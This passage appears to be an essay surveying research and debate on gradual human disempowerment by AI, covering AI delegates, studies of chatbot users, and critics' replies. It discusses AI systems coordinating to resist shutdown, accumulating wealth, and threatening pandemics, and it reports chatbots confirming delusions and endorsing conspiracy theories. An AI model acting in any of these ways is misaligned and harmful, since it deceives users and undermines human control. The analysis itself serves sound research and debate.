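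Even someone with strong rights can lose most of the gain if their delegate is weak. Two evenly matched delegates might settle at about $700 per household. But if the company's delegate figures out that the household would accept $400, it can offer $401 and refuse to go higher. That deal is still efficient in the economist's sense. People who have nothing the company wants don't get an offer.

Frictionless bargaining would help most with harms that come from competition. Two firms might both prefer to keep people in charge of important decisions, but each fear that the other will remove people first. If their delegates could easily strike an agreement that both firms trusted, both could hold back. Douglas doesn't say which dangers would remain, but in the same passage he warns against treating gradual disempowerment as purely a problem of competition. He writes that some patterns in society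 gain influence even without rivals, and that a technology can make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as certain drugs do. Even a perfectly faithful delegate wouldn't prevent that kind of harm, because it would help its owner buy the drug.

Existing AI delegates are still some way from representing their users faithfully. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join debates on its own, write an opinion on the user's behalf and rank proposed group statements. The user can correct it afterwards. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations.

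Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where 1 means essentially identical. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview about the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents acting alone opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Having more notes about a user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were expressing the underlying model's view instead of the user's. The evidence is suggestive at best, because only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and similar opinions can still be accurate if users really do agree. Still, the agents seem to have done worse without a topic interview, which is the mode that saves people time. They also only had to express opinions, which is easier than bargaining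 against a better-equipped opponent.

Duvenaud also warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI systems can use coordination tools more easily than people can. He expects people to keep giving AI systems bitcoin wallets and telling them to make money. If such systems could also make reliable agreements with one another, they might be very hard to shut down. He would probably still speed up work on coordination tools, though he said it isn't clear whether doing so would help or hurt.

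### Buying time

If the tools are late, people could try to stay useful for longer. In his May 2025 post, Douglas complained that the world seems to be aiming for AI agents that replace people, and called for more work on AI that complements them. He expects full automation eventually, but thinks there will first be a period in which AI outperforms people and people working with AI outperform AI alone. He called this period "a particularly crucial window for doing useful things". He wants to lengthen this period by making people with AI more capable sooner and by delaying the point at which people add nothing to what AI can do alone. He also suspects that many developers build fully general agents because that is the obvious target, and that better ideas for other designs would lead some of them to build something else.

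One commenter on the post saw little benefit in making human labour more productive for a short time, because the forces behind gradual disempowerment would apply almost as strongly if AI companies kept much of the control and the help wasn't widely spread. The commenter also argued that the most effective way to make AI more helpful to people is to make it more capable in general, which brings their replacement closer. Douglas conceded that his approach makes the problem worse in some ways, but his best guess was that a solution basically requires it. Another commenter argued that developers have a strong reason not to stop at a tool that still needs a person, because much of the value of automation comes only when a machine can do the whole job, including the rare difficult cases.

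The point about access seems to me the hardest to answer. If a company's lobbyists have excellent AI help and its workers have only basic help, a longer window gives the lobbyists more time too.

Workshop Labs, a start-up that Duvenaud advises, planned to deal with this by giving people control of their own replacements. A user would upload personal data to a secure store, the company would train an assistant on it, and the user would collect whatever the assistant earned. Duvenaud accepts that the value of anyone's personal data falls to zero in the long run. He also worries that if everybody makes a digital copy of themselves, the scheme could speed up the process it is meant to soften. He suspects that people will have AI that is truly loyal to them only if they physically own it, which makes him more favourable to openly available models. He expects governments to restrict those models.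 He thinks the danger of biological weapons is a good reason for controls, but expects the controls to go too far.

The window is also less useful if people stop using their own judgement during it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest for the risk that users would come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI or let it make value-laden decisions for them. In a check against human ratings on a four-level scale, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings differed by at most one level.

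Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might confirm a delusion or make up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory the chatbot had endorsed. Sharma and colleagues regard such figures as a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never come back to mention it. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, the largest category.

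These rates describe individuals in single conversations and don't measure political power. Under the study's definition, a person who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered, even if they have no influence. That would include a citizen who understands that their vote no longer matters.

The user ratings are more worrying for anyone hoping that the tools will get better on their own. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in who leaves ratings could explain it. If companies train their systems on this kind of approval, they may produce advisers that people like but shouldn't trust.

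The study also connects this to the period Douglas wants to prolong. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, while their human members mostly pass on what the AI suggests, important work could drift away from human values even while a person nominally does it. Prolonging the period would then help only to the extent that the people in those teams still thought for themselves.

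## What do critics say, and how well do the authors answer?

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly accept that AI could end wages for most people and leave governments with less reason to listen to them, but they doubt that everyone would lose power. Somebody would still own the machines and run the government, so several expect a small group to end up with far too much influence, which they regard as a different danger with different remedies.

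### Owners with loyal AI advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of online notes that its author calls "very rough", argues that people who lose their wages can still live on what they own. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, these may fall to the bare cost of running the systems, because anyone can add more computers. If AI wages stay high, governments can tax them at over 50% and give the money to people. The author concedes that only a few people would end up with economic power, but maintains that it would stay with humans.

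Owners would also have to stop their share from shrinking. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano gives a reason to think they could. Suppose AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as those systems, and people would keep about 99% in total. They wouldn't need to be clever themselves, because a loyal AI adviser could copy whatever strategy worked for a rival.

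Copying can fail, though. People want many things besides future influence. If they hold 99% of resources but spend only a tenth of that on gaining influence, while AI systems spend their entire 1%, the AI systems end up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss rather than a continuing decline. Some strategies also don't work for people. An AI system that can't fall ill could threaten to start a pandemic, but its human rivals couldn't make the same threat back.

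A lasting gap in returns would do more damage. In an invented example, AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while people spend 3 percentage points of their annual return on living expenses. If both earn 10% a year, the AI systems own half of all wealth after about 166 years. If the AI systems earn 20% and people still earn 10%, this takes about 40 years.

AI systems can build up wealth only if they can own it, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds no good explanation of why they would own it. Competition gives an owner a reason to stop supervising an AI system, but not to let the system keep the profits.

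A commenter on LessWrong told Douglas they thought total disempowerment unlikely as long as the world avoids a global war, AI systems don't get strong property rights, and politicians remain aware of what is happening and able to change it. Douglas mostly agreed that these conditions matter. He expects the one about AI rights to fail first, though he thinks serious disempowerment could happen without any of them failing completely. Duvenaud also doubts that people can forever deny legal personhood to the most productive beings around.

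Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people could own AI systems without controlling them, even if AIs have no rights. He would add a seventh claim to the six in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people and firms who let their AI systems act autonomously will outcompete those who keep control, so people will direct fewer and fewer systems. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thinks wrongly assumes that owning an AI system means controlling it.

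But owners already get paid despite having very little control. Douglas told the LessWrong commenter that he had very little sense of what his own shares were doing, and that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what happens in their companies. The commenter agreed, but saw no massive gap between what shareholders want and what companies do, and expected AI-run companies to keep paying their owners. Autonomy alone doesn't explain why those payments would stop, so an account of how everyone loses power needs a further reason.

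When Wiblin raised the ownership argument in the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but they largely missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. As far as he understands, they became slightly poorer in absolute terms. He also mentioned kings, who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads.

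The comparison simplifies the history. Many English landowners grew rich from the coal under their estates and the towns built on them. Their steep decline came after the 1870s, when imported grain pushed down farm rents. The comparison also doesn't fit shareholders in AI companies very well, because they would own the new asset, whereas the aristocrats owned land and were overtaken by the owners of newer assets. It fits a person with a house and a modest pension much better. Duvenaud pointed out that an ordinary investor who expected AI to be the next big thing couldn't buy shares directly in Anthropic or xAI, which were both private at the time.

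He admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would eventually lose even a small income from the machine economy. He thinks they could plausibly keep one but would be very vulnerable, like a useless head of state who doesn't understand the country. Property taxes already push some older people out of houses bigger than they need, and he can imagine a similar tax on people who occupy land that machines could use more productively.

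The ownership argument shows that losing wages would not necessarily disempower all of humanity, but it applies much less to people who own little. The richest tenth of American households hold the great majority of the country's shares. Without wages, most other households would depend on political decisions for their income.

### Would people notice and stop it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, unlike a coup, which may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone sees it coming. People could study disempowerment as it happened, with far better AI to help them. If everyone were losing, everyone would also have a strong reason to stop it. The author concludes that much of the work can wait.

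In the notes, the author also questions how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were loyal and truthful. These leaders could ask their systems where events were heading and get an honest answer. They could also cooperate more easily because there are only a few dozen of them and they deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who cheats can expect retaliation. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, even with alignment solved, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

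Culture might also correct itself. AI could produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money would still choose what to consume. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. The LessWrong commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning on the promise to feed people instead of building gold statues to AI gods. Even if AI-made media had brainwashed a tenth of the population into preferring the statues, the commenter asked why everyone else would follow.

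Someone in the same discussion replied by citing climate change, where a scientific consensus hasn't produced enough action. The commenter replied that the scientific reports were less gloomy than this suggested, and that the world would hardly be so prosperous if coordination were that difficult.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself contains the best answer. Its author tried to build the strongest version of the threat and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 companies develop advanced AI and hundreds of others adapt it for customers. Many customers prefer systems that play down distant dangers. These customers say they don't care what happens in 20 years, and they adopt beliefs that make it seem fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects. Truthful AI is still for sale, but most people deny that it is more truthful than the alternatives and take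 its warnings as an attack on their status. Those who do listen disapprove of what is happening and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

Everyone in this scenario could be right about the present. An excellent forecasting system could be available to all of them and make little difference, because people would choose one that told them something more comfortable. The scenario is only a story, but it is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave higher than average approval to conversations that risked misleading them or replacing their judgement.

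Another LessWrong commenter compared the problem to a conservation law, because if people lack wisdom, an AI system that follows their preferences won't create it from nothing. Developers could build systems that favour the wishes people would keep after careful thought, but then the developers decide which wishes count, and users are no longer fully in control. Kulveit responded that a system starting from people's conflicting values could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He added that the way today's AI systems extend human values sometimes seems "surprisingly sane", so people may get lucky.

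Voters can still act. For example, a town can refuse a data centre by withholding the land, electricity and permits the company needs.

Voters' power to refuse data centres is weak evidence of how they would fare in a world that no longer needed workers. Most of them now live in households that earn wages and pay taxes, and a data centre's drawbacks are local and easy to see. A town that refuses a data centre can't stop another town from accepting it, and the refusal doesn't slow automation in the town's own offices. A harder test would be a vote to keep people in jobs that rival firms or countries had already given to machines.

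The objection does limit the thesis, because people may notice the drift and oppose it. The advice to leave the work until later is weaker, because people who respond only when the harm is obvious may no longer be able to stop it. Epistemic tools are most useful for early warning.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss at all. Its author says people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI systems that are truly aligned and better at the job. Duvenaud thinks existing people should get to decide roughly what happens to the future, whatever they then choose. That would let them hand over a great deal, as long as they choose to and competition doesn't force them.

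### A slide without a fight

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds the sociology thin in both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Jedlička welcomes their attention to politics, culture and the economy, but objects that both show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition" and include only feedback that makes matters worse.

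Jedlička wants scenarios to specify social mechanisms, meaning recurring processes through which people and institutions influence what a technology does. People will organise for and against AI, and countries will adopt it at different speeds. Some users will grow attached to it, while others will resist because they feel pushed. Such processes could reverse a trend or split it into several, so a single smooth path to disempowerment is unlikely.

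People also respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology exists. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold in AI development.

The criticism about feedback goes too far, because *Gradual Disempowerment* includes checks such as market regulation and argues that AI will weaken them. Its point about students avoiding jobs they expect to disappear also describes a self-fulfilling expectation. Kulveit and colleagues say only that the distortions "may be mutually reinforcing". But they don't explain how strong the opposition would have to be to succeed, or what would make it fail, and an argument about the default outcome needs that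 explanation.

Readers sympathetic to the thesis have asked for the same thing. The LessWrong commenter wanted a simple story in which every step seems plausible and AI ends up in charge, rather than shareholders or dictators. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks for examples of harmful activities that competition would reward, such as no longer producing food, and an estimate of how strongly it would reward them. Duvenaud says any particular scenario sounds far-fetched when it is set so far in the future and the surrounding changes are missing. That is fair, but without a specific scenario readers have little to check.

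Conflict wouldn't necessarily help people. Opposition could speed up disempowerment, for example by provoking the crackdown on activists that Duvenaud expects. If Jedlička is right, the future is therefore less predictable but not clearly safer. Forecasts can also affect the outcome, since a credible warning of disempowerment might start the movement that prevents it, and would then look like a mistake.

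### A starting point that may be too hopeful

Mowshowitz agrees with nearly everything in the paper and thinks its arguments are stronger than the authors claim. He divides the future into two phases. In the first, people have to align AI and prevent its worst misuse. In the second, they have to keep control of a world where AI is better than them at essentially everything. He thinks the paper describes what happens by default in the second phase, and he knows of no good solution.

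He criticizes the proposed remedies. If measurement shows that people are losing influence, he asks what anyone would do about it. He thinks rules against AI ownership would fail because many people would agree to act as fronts. Human overseers would know that they couldn't judge the decisions in front of them, and that their employer might replace them if they argued. He assumes the world will develop versions of better democracy, AI delegates and forecasting anyway. He thinks things would be even more hopeless without them, but he doesn't think they deal with the central problem.

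Mowshowitz supports this by reasoning about competition and offers no new evidence. His pessimism depends on the claim that governments and firms can't restrain one another, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes. He sees some hope in asking an aligned AI smarter than people how to prevent gradual disempowerment, though he wouldn't want that to be the main plan. The AI's advice could come too late if people had already done something irreversible, such as making very advanced AI available to everyone.

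Another critic accepts the paper's model but thinks the decline began before AI. Kulveit and his coauthors start from societies that serve people fairly well and could notice if that changed. The critic argues that public reasoning and institutions have already deteriorated enough to make people hand over more decisions, and faster. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of Americans at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites.

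Neither finding is conclusive. Literacy is only one part of collective judgement, as the critic acknowledges, and other political scientists dispute the conclusion about elites, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues. But if the critic is right, tools for reasoning and deliberation are more urgent than the paper implies. They would also have to work for people who struggle with long texts, and in institutions that already often ignore majorities.

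### Loyal AI for everyone

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, would put the effort elsewhere. The "intelligence curse" is the idea that powerful people and institutions will stop investing in ordinary people once AI does the work, much as rulers with oil can neglect their citizens. Greenblatt doubts that this would disempower all humans or cause huge numbers of deaths. He wrote the post in about an hour and a half to suggest what people who do worry about this should work on.

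His first proposal is to make AI companies let outsiders retrain their models. The companies could keep the models secure and still charge for their use, but other firms would compete to produce versions loyal to the user. Some safeguard would have to block help with biological weapons, but the AI companies couldn't otherwise use their terms of service to control what the versions did. If the proposal worked, it would ease the fear Duvenaud expressed later that year that civilians will get only hobbled AI.

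Greenblatt also wants every person to have a capable, loyal AI representative before people lose their power. It could invest their money as well as anyone else's AI could, and warn them when shareholders were about to lose control of a company or voters were about to lose control of a democracy. He thinks this would mostly solve the problem. His remaining priority is to make the public aware of what AI can do, through frequent model releases and demonstrations, so that people negotiate while they still have bargaining power. He considers AI-assisted coordination and faster government processes valuable but hard to advance now, and would leave research on aligning civilisation largely to the AI representatives.

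One commenter argued that governments and large companies will use AI better than ordinary people while the user's skill still matters, and that by the time AI is so good that skill no longer matters, ordinary people will already have lost. The commenter also doubted that a representative could do much for a worker who had nothing to bargain with. Another reader objected that the powerful are not a single group, and that rivals with different interests would sometimes protect a system that others wanted to corrupt.

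Kulveit (2025) replied to Greenblatt in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that if people get AI representatives, companies and states will get more powerful ones because they can pay for more computing. A large company can already hire better lawyers than its critics can, but one clever person can sometimes outwit it because its thinking still happens in human brains, a limit that AI removes. Kulveit would bet that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you". A company's AI systems can also share information and pursue one plan, while the representatives of millions of people serve many different aims.

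Kulveit's argument about unequal AI is a serious problem for the strategy-stealing argument, which assumes that everyone's AI is about equally good. But unequal AI is less of a problem for large shareholders, who can pay for the best, so his argument doesn't answer a commenter who asked him why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders.

Kulveit thinks AI representatives would help at the margin, but that people also need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens. One reader suggested that the government give each citizen an equally powerful AI representative and let the representatives debate in a parliament with fixed rules. That would reduce the inequality between representatives, but citizens would rely on the government to run the system fairly.

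In another online discussion, one of the paper's authors said he wasn't certain that loyal AI for everyone would fail. He said it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter at the same time. Two states in an arms race might use AI diplomats to end it, or the diplomats might find new ways to make threats and commitments that rule out a settlement. Researchers could start studying this now by having stronger and weaker AI systems bargain with one another. Kulveit's group tried this, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.
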